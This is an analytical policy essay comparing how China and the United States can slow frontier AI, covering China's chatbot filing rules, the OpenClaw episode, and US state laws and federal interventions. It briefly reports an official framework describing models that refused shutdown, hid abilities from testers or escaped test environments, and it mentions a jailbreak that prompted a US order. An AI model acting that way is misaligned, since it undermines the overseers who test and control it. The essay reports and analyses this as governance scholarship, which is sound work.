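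Subsidies can also change what companies report more than what they do. Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, warn that pressure from above can lead companies to adopt AI symbolically or rebrand existing work as AI. Citing earlier research, they attribute a rise in AI patents in 2019 and 2020 partly to provincial subsidies and targets. Unsurprisingly, invention patents dominated, since they earned much larger subsidies than other types. Some of these patents surely reflect real inventions, but a city that pays for patents will get more of them even if its AI doesn't improve.

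Companies that do adopt AI may not benefit much. Zeng and colleagues find that AI helps more in fields where the technology is already well integrated, and they advise other companies to wait. But in their main estimates, even in the most AI-ready field, the extra benefit only roughly cancels out the negative effect of AI capability on revenue per employee. In less ready fields, the net effect is negative. A city that pushes every local factory to use AI may be paying some of them to become less productive, at least in the short run.

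The waste can spread if Beijing misjudges why local pilots succeeded. *Policy Experimentation in China* examined the country's policy experiments since 1980 and found that more than 80% favored richer places. Local politicians also put extra resources into making their pilots succeed, which the rest of the country could not match when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem. An AI program that works in Shenzhen, with its many engineers and technology companies, could easily disappoint in a poor inland city.

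### Does the competition speed up frontier AI or mainly adoption?

Local competition probably speeds up adoption more than frontier development. Most of the tools, such as vouchers for using models, government purchases and trial projects, help companies use existing AI. Wang and Wu's findings on startups offer some evidence that this can be worthwhile. Software startups with substantially higher AI capability registered about one more product the next year, compared with an average of nine. The gains came mainly in startups that also tested their ideas with customers, so a subsidy for AI alone might achieve little.

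*Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) also concludes, from interviews with experts, that competition between regional clusters for talent and capital was advancing Chinese AI, mainly in consumer products. Its evidence seems to come from before about 2020, so it does not cover today's large models.

The best argument that local competition advances frontier AI is that cities lower companies' startup costs. A young company with a promising method may need cheap computing power before private investors will support it, and if several cities offer help, one skeptical official cannot end the project. Adoption can also provide revenue that developers can spend on better models.

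A frontier developer needs a very large number of advanced chips in one place, but local competition tends to spread them out. Thirty cities with 1,000 chips each cannot easily combine them for one training run. Chips that sit idle in a local data center are also unavailable to developers that could use them. US export controls limit how many of the best chips China can get, so scattering them could slow its strongest developers.

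DeepSeek's success does not prove that local promotion works, although it is sometimes cited as proof. The Hangzhou company, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early computing power. Hangzhou's engineers and universities probably helped, but the city had both before it began handing out computing vouchers.

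## Who can slow AI down in China?

The Communist Party's central leadership can slow or stop AI development anywhere in China. Below it, the national internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, and the central government can restrain local governments that overspend on AI. But no body that can restrain AI is independent of the party leadership, which also promotes AI development.

| Body | What it can hold up | Its position |
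|---|---|---|
| Party leadership and State Council | Anything, including training | Set the national goal of promoting AI |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its provincial offices | The public launch of generative AI services | Separate from the industry ministry, but part of the Party apparatus |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Unsafe software, through warnings and standards | Also promotes the AI industry |
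| National Development and Reform Commission | Duplicated local investment | Also plans economic growth |
| State security and police ministries | Activities that they consider security threats | Do not promote the industry, but answer to the same leadership |
| National People's Congress | Anything, by passing a law | Legislates under Party leadership |
| Provincial and city governments | Local trials, such as those of self-driving cars | Compete to promote AI |
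| Courts | Individual companies, mainly through damages after harm | Cannot strike down legislation |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest to a separate safety regulator, because its main job is to control online information and security. But it is also the office of a Party commission. In 2024 its director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline approvals for large models and cut companies' compliance costs.

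Authority is also spread across many bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds the science and foreign ministries and the army to the list. It compares this to Washington, where no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions.

### The approval that public AI services need

China's main rules on generative AI are the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains the two central articles. Article 17 requires a company to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before it offers a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Article 4 sets the standards, which include upholding "core socialist values", avoiding discrimination and respecting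 individual rights.

In practice, Article 17 covers nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public, but it does not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this filing is a license. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes both positions. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. After interviewing Chinese lawyers in 2024, Bit Wise concluded that the filing is in effect a license, because regulators test models before launch and can block them.

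The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) now approves services quickly. It had completed 190 filings by August 2024 and 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by October 31. That is about 56 new filings a month since February.

Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration for products that use a model the CAC has already approved. Shanghai's total had reached 211 by early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

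At this pace, approval probably does little to slow the industry as a whole, though it could delay particular companies for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot count the models still waiting.

### How Apple's AI got through

Apple's filing shows how the provincial and national offices work together. On July 15, 2026, the CAC announced that it had completed filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence (Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026)). The applicant was an Apple subsidiary in Shanghai, and the filing number begins with "Shanghai", according to Sina's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026).

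Lawyers described the usual steps to Bit Wise:

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is mostly a formality.
2. For a public generative AI service, it then submits a much larger file, including its own safety assessment, its rules for labeling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates test accounts so that the provincial CAC office can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside testers for this.
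4. If the results are unsatisfactory, the company retrains the model and the testers try again, sometimes for several rounds.
5. The national CAC completes the filing and adds the service to its public list.

The lawyers disagreed about how much the provincial offices decide. Some said these offices run their own tests, and others said they only forward documents to Beijing. Practice may differ by province and may have changed since 2024.

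Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, about 21 months before China approved it. The CAC may not have caused the whole delay, because Apple also needed local partners. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) names Baidu and Alibaba as partners.

A company cannot formally fail this process. It adjusts the model and tries again, so the CAC can delay a launch indefinitely without announcing a refusal, and the company has no published decision to challenge. But the company can keep training better models while it waits.

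### What the assessment tests for

The tests mainly concern what a model says. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has supported the filing process since November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods
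- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice

A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for every other risk. To pass, the company must show that at least 90% of the sampled answers are free of all 31 risks.

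The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and beliefs, so the company can't pass by making the model refuse every political question.

The standard also covers training data. A company may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". This rule could slow a developer down a little, but it does not limit how capable the model may become.

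None of the 31 risks is about a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A question about weapons might fall under terrorism or national security, but a 90% pass rate would be a poor safeguard there, because a model could pass even if one answer in ten gave working instructions for a pathogen. That is far more serious than a company being embarrassed by offensive answers.

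Regulators treat some products, such as AI companions, more strictly. New rules require a security assessment when an AI companion service launches, changes substantially, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the University of Cologne. The rules also ban virtual partners for minors, although the final version softened several other requirements, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

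### How Beijing restrains local governments

Beijing can also slow AI by stopping provinces and cities from building too much. In July 2025, Xi Jinping told a conference on urban policy that new projects were always the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025).

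The rebuke was partly about a problem Beijing had created. Analysts cited by Chinascope noted that the central government's own call had prompted the local investment. Xi's concern was also economic, since too many factories and data centers push prices down and waste money whether or not the technology is dangerous.

The firmest measures that followed were for electric-vehicle makers. The State Council promised to curb "irrational competition" among them and require them to pay suppliers within 60 days, according to Particle.news' *Xi Jinping Orders Discipline in EV and AI Expansion*.

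For AI, Beijing relied more on planning and advice. Xi called for overall planning of computing power at a Politburo session in April 2025, according to CSET's translation. In October, the Cyberspace Administration of China and National Development and Reform Commission's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) urged lower-level governments to use the same AI systems as the governments above them. That should cut duplicate purchases, but the guidelines cover only governments' own use of AI.

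Beijing does not appear to have set a public limit on how many provinces may promote AI, and Hangzhou, Chengdu and Suzhou all adopted their AI promotion rules after Xi's remark. Local officials seem to have taken the remark as a warning against wasteful projects, which left them free to announce better ones.

### The OpenClaw case

In early 2026, local governments in China subsidized the AI agent OpenClaw while national bodies warned about its security. The open-source software, created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, can operate a computer and carry out tasks for its user. A badly configured copy could expose the user's files or give an attacker access to the computer.

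The industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database warned about security risks from OpenClaw in early February, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). A month later, nearly a thousand people reportedly queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it.

Local governments then offered money:

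- Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for "one-person companies", and Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw-based advances in robotics and industry, Fortune (2026) reported.
- A high-tech zone in Hefei offered OpenClaw projects up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*.

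Within days, the central government told state agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. The industry ministry's database published security guidelines, and the central bank warned about AI in finance (Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*).

Longgang carried on, holding an "OpenClaw conference" on March 14 with the developer Moonshot AI, whose engineers installed the software for free, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. Shenzhen Government Online describes an agent nicknamed "Government Lobster" (after OpenClaw's mascot) that works inside a government network and is protected by existing cloud security.

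The reports confirm that local governments pushed AI forward while the central government was more cautious, but the local governments were not defying Beijing. Beijing restricted OpenClaw on official devices and told other users how to configure it, and it did not forbid the subsidies. Longgang's draft cited a central government report in support of its plans, according to teiss. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* concluded that the central authorities had no unified policy and seemed to be tacitly allowing local experiments.

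Central officials then turned to general rules. In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A standards body also published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards.

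National guidelines came about three months after the first warning, which is fairly quick. But in that time local governments helped put the software on many more computers.

### Could a province, a court or the press slow AI down?

No province appears to have delayed or tightened AI policy against Beijing's wishes. In both the OpenClaw case and the duplication of data centers, local governments wanted to go faster than Beijing did. Even Shenzhen's strict rules for self-driving cars came after Beijing had asked the city to take the lead in that field.

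A province could try to require safety tests for large models, but Beijing could have the rule changed through recording and review, and local developers might leave before then.

A provincial CAC office could delay AI more quietly by taking longer to test models. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the process is confidential. But provincial offices also work under the province's Party committee, which usually wants local companies to succeed.

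Courts can make AI companies more careful by awarding damages. The Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to generative AI software in an opinion described in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). A victim must show both that the AI caused harm and that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard is harsher for AI in physical form, such as robots.

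A developer of autonomous agents therefore has some reason to test them thoroughly. But a court would act only after an injury, and it could not overrule a national decision to go ahead.

Chinese media have exposed some problems, including idle data centers, which they reported on in 2025. Such publicity can embarrass local officials, especially if Beijing already dislikes the project. But the Party controls the media, so a newspaper campaign against the leadership's AI strategy is hard to imagine. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic.

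Scholars have more room to argue for caution, as long as they advise the government rather than oppose it. Several groups have drafted model AI laws, and leading legal scholars have discussed extreme risks in their proposals, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI. A Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, but the National People's Congress has not yet passed such a law.

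### Plans for an AI emergency

China's leaders have said more about AI catastrophes than the chatbot tests suggest. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued more detailed guidance in September 2025. Its emergency guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They divide the response into preparation, monitoring, rescue and recovery.

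Zhang and colleagues consider the preparation stage underdeveloped. National rules already require some incident reporting, but they focus on harmful content and security breaches. It is unclear whether a company would have to report a model that deceived its own developers if no data leaked and no system failed.

The researchers want regulators to make developers adopt *frontier safety policies*, which are much like the safety frameworks SB 53 requires. Such policies are still voluntary in China.

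The most detailed Chinese proposal for limiting AI development is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which call for extra safeguards, and "red lines", which can trigger limits on further development or release. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Shanghai's own AI regulation provides for reviews of high-risk products, but neither Shanghai nor Beijing appears to have made the framework's red lines legally binding.

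Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test models before release and throughout their use. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the separate Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then.

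TC260 published the newest official document, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on September 14 under the CAC's guidance. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It says that AI must always remain under human control and that China should study common rules for catastrophic risks.

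The same framework makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first task". It is guidance and has no legal force of its own. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says regulators can still use it as a standard for judging companies. That could matter a lot in China, where companies depend on regulators' goodwill, but regulators can also choose not to apply it.

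Officials may not regard the worst risks as urgent. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over highly advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The report came out in late 2025, before the most striking incidents with AI agents.

### Could Beijing stop AI, and would it?

One view is that central control would let China stop AI development quickly and completely. If Xi decided that training larger models was too dangerous, no opposition party or court could block his order. The CAC could freeze new filings, state-owned telecom companies could cut off computing power, and local leaders would risk their careers by resisting.

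Beijing's 2021 crackdown on cryptocurrency mining is a precedent for how quickly it could slow AI development. Most visible mining in China shut down within months, though some miners later resumed in secret. A large AI training run would be harder to hide than a small mining operation because it needs thousands of advanced chips in one place.

An order to stop also could not recall models that are already public. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can copy and modify with little oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the previous official framework's technical answers to this problem unsatisfying.

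Beijing would also need to know when to stop AI development. The filing tests are designed to catch forbidden content, so a model with dangerous abilities could pass them if no official had looked for those abilities. Testing is improving, and one state-backed institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. But regulators would still depend heavily on what developers told them about models in training.

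The opposing view is that these powers are useless if the leadership doesn't want to use them, because nobody else can force it to. The leadership does not currently seem to want a general slowdown. In September 2026, when Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing frontier AI worldwide, the analyst Lian Jye Su said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

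Both views are probably right. Beijing has stronger means of slowing AI than any US state, and it already applies one of them to every public chatbot. It also checks its local governments, at least when they waste money. But no one checks Beijing itself, so if its leaders wrongly decided that AI was safe enough, the mistake would go uncorrected until they changed their minds.

People outside the leadership can try to persuade it. In September 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined foreign experts in calling for governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Five months later, AI was in the national emergency plan. The timing does not prove that they influenced the plan, but advice from trusted experts is probably the most promising way to bring about a slowdown that Beijing has not already chosen.

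## Does federalism preserve a check on acceleration that a party-state lacks?

Yes, in that a US state can restrict AI developers against the federal government's wishes, while no Chinese province could do so for long against the central government's. But the states have hardly used this power to slow frontier AI. The only known cases of a US government delaying a frontier model were in June 2026, and the federal government was responsible. Federalism could also make a national slowdown harder.

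### The argument and its origins

The argument has four premises:

1. US states hold power over AI developers that Washington cannot withdraw at will.
2. They have used that power to restrain developers.
3. The restraint reaches beyond their borders.
4. No Chinese province or city has comparable power.

If US states have such power and Chinese localities do not, federalism preserves a check that a party-state lacks. How much that check slows AI development depends on whether the states use it and how far the effects spread.

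James Madison gave the classic defense of divided power in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution. The people divide power between two levels of government, then divide each level into branches. Madison expected that "the different governments will control each other", giving the people "a double security". He was concerned about oppression by rulers or by a majority. Frontier AI is a different problem because private companies build the models, and development can continue if Washington mostly leaves them alone. A state that wants to slow AI therefore has to restrain the companies as well as resist Washington.

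Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis added a second defense of federalism in 1932, when he dissented from a decision striking down an Oklahoma law that required new ice companies to get a license. He argued that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country." Illinois's audits fit this idea well, since Congress can see how they work before requiring them nationally. But one state's policy on frontier AI can affect people in other states. A California rule that delayed a model could delay it for people in Ohio, and a dangerous model from a state with no rules could harm people anywhere.

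Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that praise for state experiments hides how often officials use algorithms without legislative approval, and that people can invoke their rights only after the harm has occurred. Their examples are mostly public services such as welfare and immigration, but their objection about timing also applies to the frontier laws, because most of the incidents that developers must report involve harm that has already happened.

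### Can Washington take the power away?

Congress can take away much of it with an ordinary statute, so the protection for state AI laws is largely political.

Columbia law professor Herbert Wechsler argued in *The Political Safeguards of Federalism* (1954) that the states should rely mainly on politics to protect their authority from the national government. Every state has two senators, and presidents are elected state by state. National politicians therefore need support from the states and tend to hesitate before overriding them.

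The record on AI fits fairly well with the view that Washington cannot withdraw the states' power at will, if "at will" means without having to persuade anyone independent. Supporters of preemption have tried since May 2025 to get it through Congress, and the Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1. Beijing, by contrast, can get a Chinese province to drop a regulation with a phone call.

But a political safeguard lasts only while politicians disagree. If both parties came to see AI as a wartime race with China, they could quickly override the states, just when a state's caution might be most useful. A simple majority of senators can also change the filibuster, since it is only a Senate rule.

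Car pollution rules show the risk of relying on federal permission, which California needs to set stricter standards than Washington's. In June 2025, Trump signed resolutions that canceled the permission for several California rules, including its plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Congress had passed the resolutions by simple majorities, using a procedure for canceling federal agency rules that avoids the filibuster. SB 53 is safer because it never needed federal permission.

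### Have the states restrained developers?

They have restrained developers only lightly. The frontier laws mostly require disclosure, and none of them is known to have delayed a model.

The best reply is that a check can matter before a state fully uses it. California could turn its disclosure duties into a licensing system by passing another statute, and developers know this. Its attorney general can also sue under general laws, as the case against OpenAI shows.

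The federal government has also failed to stop the states from adding rules. State legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, dismissed Trump's threat, saying of the state, "we're pretty independent." The states have thus checked Trump's deregulation, though they have not visibly slowed AI.

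States with the power to slow AI development may still choose not to use it. A state law needs the approval of the legislature and usually the governor, and companies can lobby both. Governors, rather than the federal government, removed the provisions most likely to delay a model when Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Kathy Hochul insisted on weakening the RAISE Act.

### Does the restraint reach beyond the states that impose it?

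The political scientist David Vogel described how one state's rules can spread in *Trading Up* (1995). California set strict limits on car pollution, and carmakers could not afford to abandon such a large market. Once they were making cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere, and other states and Congress moved toward California's standards. Vogel called this the *California effect*. He contrasted it with the *Delaware effect*, in which states compete for companies by loosening their rules. (The tax exemptions for data centers look more like Delaware's approach.)

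The frontier laws seem well placed to spread in this way. They apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law firm adds that on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match all three laws.

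The laws may not have made developers do anything new. Leading companies had safety frameworks before SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The three states may have set a national standard or just written into law what the largest companies were already doing.

Writing an existing practice into law can still be useful, because the law binds companies that would otherwise have skipped the practice and makes it harder for the others to stop. The Illinois audit also goes beyond common practice. If developers extend those audits to all their models and customers from 2028, that will be much better evidence of a California effect than their existing frameworks are.

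The effect is likely to be weaker for a rule that delays models. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the US, 40% of it in the three states, and expects a new model to add 10% to its revenue. If the states require six months of testing before release, the developer loses $500 million by waiting everywhere but only $200 million by releasing the model in the other 47 states first, so it would probably release there first. A rule that costs $10 million a year to comply with would not give it the same reason to treat the states differently. Companies are therefore more likely to apply a state's rule nationwide when the rule is cheap. An expensive rule could still have national effect if it restricts training itself, because a company cannot limit such a restriction to the models it sells in that state.

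Companies also need a reason to fear the regulator. Mei and Broyde argue that companies follow European rules because disobedience is expensive, not because they share Europe's values. European regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for breaking privacy law. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is less than a thousandth of that, so the state relies much more on developers' willingness to cooperate.

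### Could a Chinese locality do the same?

The best objection to the premise that a party-state lacks this check is that Chinese localities have a lot of informal power. Shenzhen can adapt national laws inside its economic zone, and local officials can carry out an unwelcome instruction slowly. But Beijing can withdraw Shenzhen's authority and replace its leaders, so neither kind of power would survive a direct conflict.

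Hong Kong comes closest to an exception because it has its own legislature and courts. But the NPC Standing Committee has final authority to interpret the Basic Law, the territory's constitution, and Beijing rewrote the election rules in 2021 so that only approved "patriots" can stand.

Nobody has seen a province try to slow AI against Beijing's wishes, so the premise that a party-state lacks this check rests on formal rules and on evidence from other kinds of dispute. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of AI governance in the US, China and France, cautions that English-language evidence on how Chinese institutions respond to feedback is patchy, and that a lack of evidence does not prove a lack of capacity. Tran also asks whether evidence of a mistake can reach a body with the authority to require a correction. In China, a province could supply the evidence, but only Beijing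 could order a national correction.

### When Washington applied the brake

In 2026, the federal government did more than any state to delay frontier models. This weakens the argument for federalism, which is most attractive if the federal government always wants speed and the states supply the caution.

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing.

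On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to make sure it complied.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a "jailbreak", a method of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had seen the method expose only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

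The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce treated access to the models as an export and used a notice that lets it confidentially tell a single company that it needs a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user abroad receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, but its order covered foreigners from every country.

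A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. A week later, Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return on July 1, 19 days after the order.

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. But it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to DW.

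The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it widely on July 9, about two weeks after the limited launch. A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was formally correct, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to accept an informal request.

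The journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the US now had licensing in practice. Conner (2026) used the same description in October in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models. The public did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. China is more open in this respect, since anyone can read its national standard for testing chatbots.

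**The September accord.** On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. As Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, explains, it asks each developer to do four things:

- track dangerous capabilities and prevent its models from launching cyberattacks
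- put a dedicated team in charge of these controls
- hire an outside auditor to check them
- have an independent board committee oversee the work

Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. It imposes no fines, and several of its practices were already common. It may still bring outside audits sooner than Illinois, whose requirement begins only in 2028.

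These federal actions restrained AI companies, but they did not constrain the federal government, which could lift them at any time. The June actions also restricted access to finished models, so the companies could keep training new ones.

Washington's use of its power to slow AI development also needs checks. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticizes the June 2 order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing two days before Commerce acted against the company. No public evidence connects the two events, but an administration could use a secret power of this kind to punish a critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

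Anthropic wanted Congress to let the government keep the power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process. That would make the use of this power more predictable, and a court could check whether officials had followed the rules.

### Two conflicts in two countries

Suppose national leaders want faster AI development, but California passes a law requiring three months of outside safety tests before any frontier model is released. The Justice Department sues, arguing that the law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, while the president's allies in Congress look for 60 Senate votes to override it. A judge might suspend the law within weeks. Otherwise, it could delay several models before the federal government managed to overturn it.

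If Shanghai's legislature considered the same rule, the city's Party secretary would probably stop it before a vote. If it passed, Beijing could ask the city to withdraw it, issue a national regulation ordering companies to ignore it, or replace the Party secretary, so the rule might never delay a model.

In the reverse case, national leaders conclude that larger models are too dangerous and order a six-month halt to training, but the states or provinces that host the data centers want to continue.

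If Congress had passed the halt as a valid statute, Texas could do little beyond refusing to help enforce it, which the rule against commandeering would allow. Such refusals have mattered for cannabis, which many states allow despite a federal ban, because the federal government has too few agents to police every seller. But frontier training takes place at a few very large sites, so federal inspectors could enforce the halt without the Texas police.

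The halt would be much more fragile if a president ordered it without Congress, as Commerce did with Anthropic's models. Texas could sue, and a judge might suspend the order while the case continued. A few months of litigation could use up most of a six-month halt.

Shenzhen could not sue to block an order from Beijing to stop AI training. Its officials could warn companies about inspections or let them describe a training run as something else, much as some cryptocurrency miners continued in secret after the 2021 ban. But those officials would risk their careers, and most large projects would probably stop within days.

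| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Center wants speed, locality objects | The locality can probably hold out for months, unless a court suspends its law or Congress overrides it | The locality gives way almost at once |
| Center wants a halt, locality resists | A statute would probably hold, but is hard to pass; a court might suspend an executive order | The halt takes effect quickly, with some secret evasion |

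Federalism therefore helps when the federal government is reckless and a state is wisely cautious, but does harm when the federal government is right to stop and a state obstructs it. A state's mistakes may also differ greatly in severity. A state that wrongly delays a safe model deprives the country of some months of benefits, while a state that blocks a necessary halt could contribute to a catastrophe.

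### Why divided power does not always favor caution

A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that the more veto players a country has, and the further apart their views are, the harder its policies are to change.

In this theory, veto players protect whatever policy already exists, cautious or not. In the US, companies can train frontier models without anyone's permission, so blocking new laws lets development continue.

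A statute to halt AI training would need the support of the House, the president and usually 60 senators, so the senators from 21 states could block it. The 21 smallest states have only about 11% of the population. The safeguards Wechsler described can therefore help senators who defend California's right to regulate AI keep SB 53 in force, and can also help senators who defend Texas's data centers prevent a national halt.

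Congress does not need the states' consent to pass laws, so the states are not veto players over federal law in the strict sense. They act through their senators, the courts, and their own legislation. The power to legislate makes them useful to people who want a slowdown, because a state can change the status quo inside its borders without waiting for Congress.

Courts can also obstruct attempts to slow AI development. According to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download. A state would face some of the same constitutional limits.

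The effect would reverse if Congress passed a strict licensing law, because a president who wanted faster development would then need Congress to repeal it. So people who want lasting restraint have good reason to seek a statute while they have the votes, even if an executive order would be quicker.

China has many bodies with a say over AI, but far fewer effective veto players. In Tsebelis's theory, a body adds no constraint if its views never differ from those of another veto player. Because the Party leadership picks the people who run the ministries and provinces, it can usually end their disagreement. It can therefore shift policy quickly toward either faster or slower AI development.

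### Is federalism doing the work?

Unlike China, the US has states with their own powers, but it also has competitive elections, independent courts and rival parties. Any of these differences might explain why California can resist Washington and Shanghai cannot resist Beijing.

Russia and Japan suggest that local elections matter more than a federal constitution as a check on central government. Russia is formally a federation, but its president can dismiss regional governors and its elections are not competitive, so its regions offer little resistance to Moscow. Japan is a unitary state with elected governors, some of whom delayed reactor restarts for years after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, even though national law gave them no formal veto.

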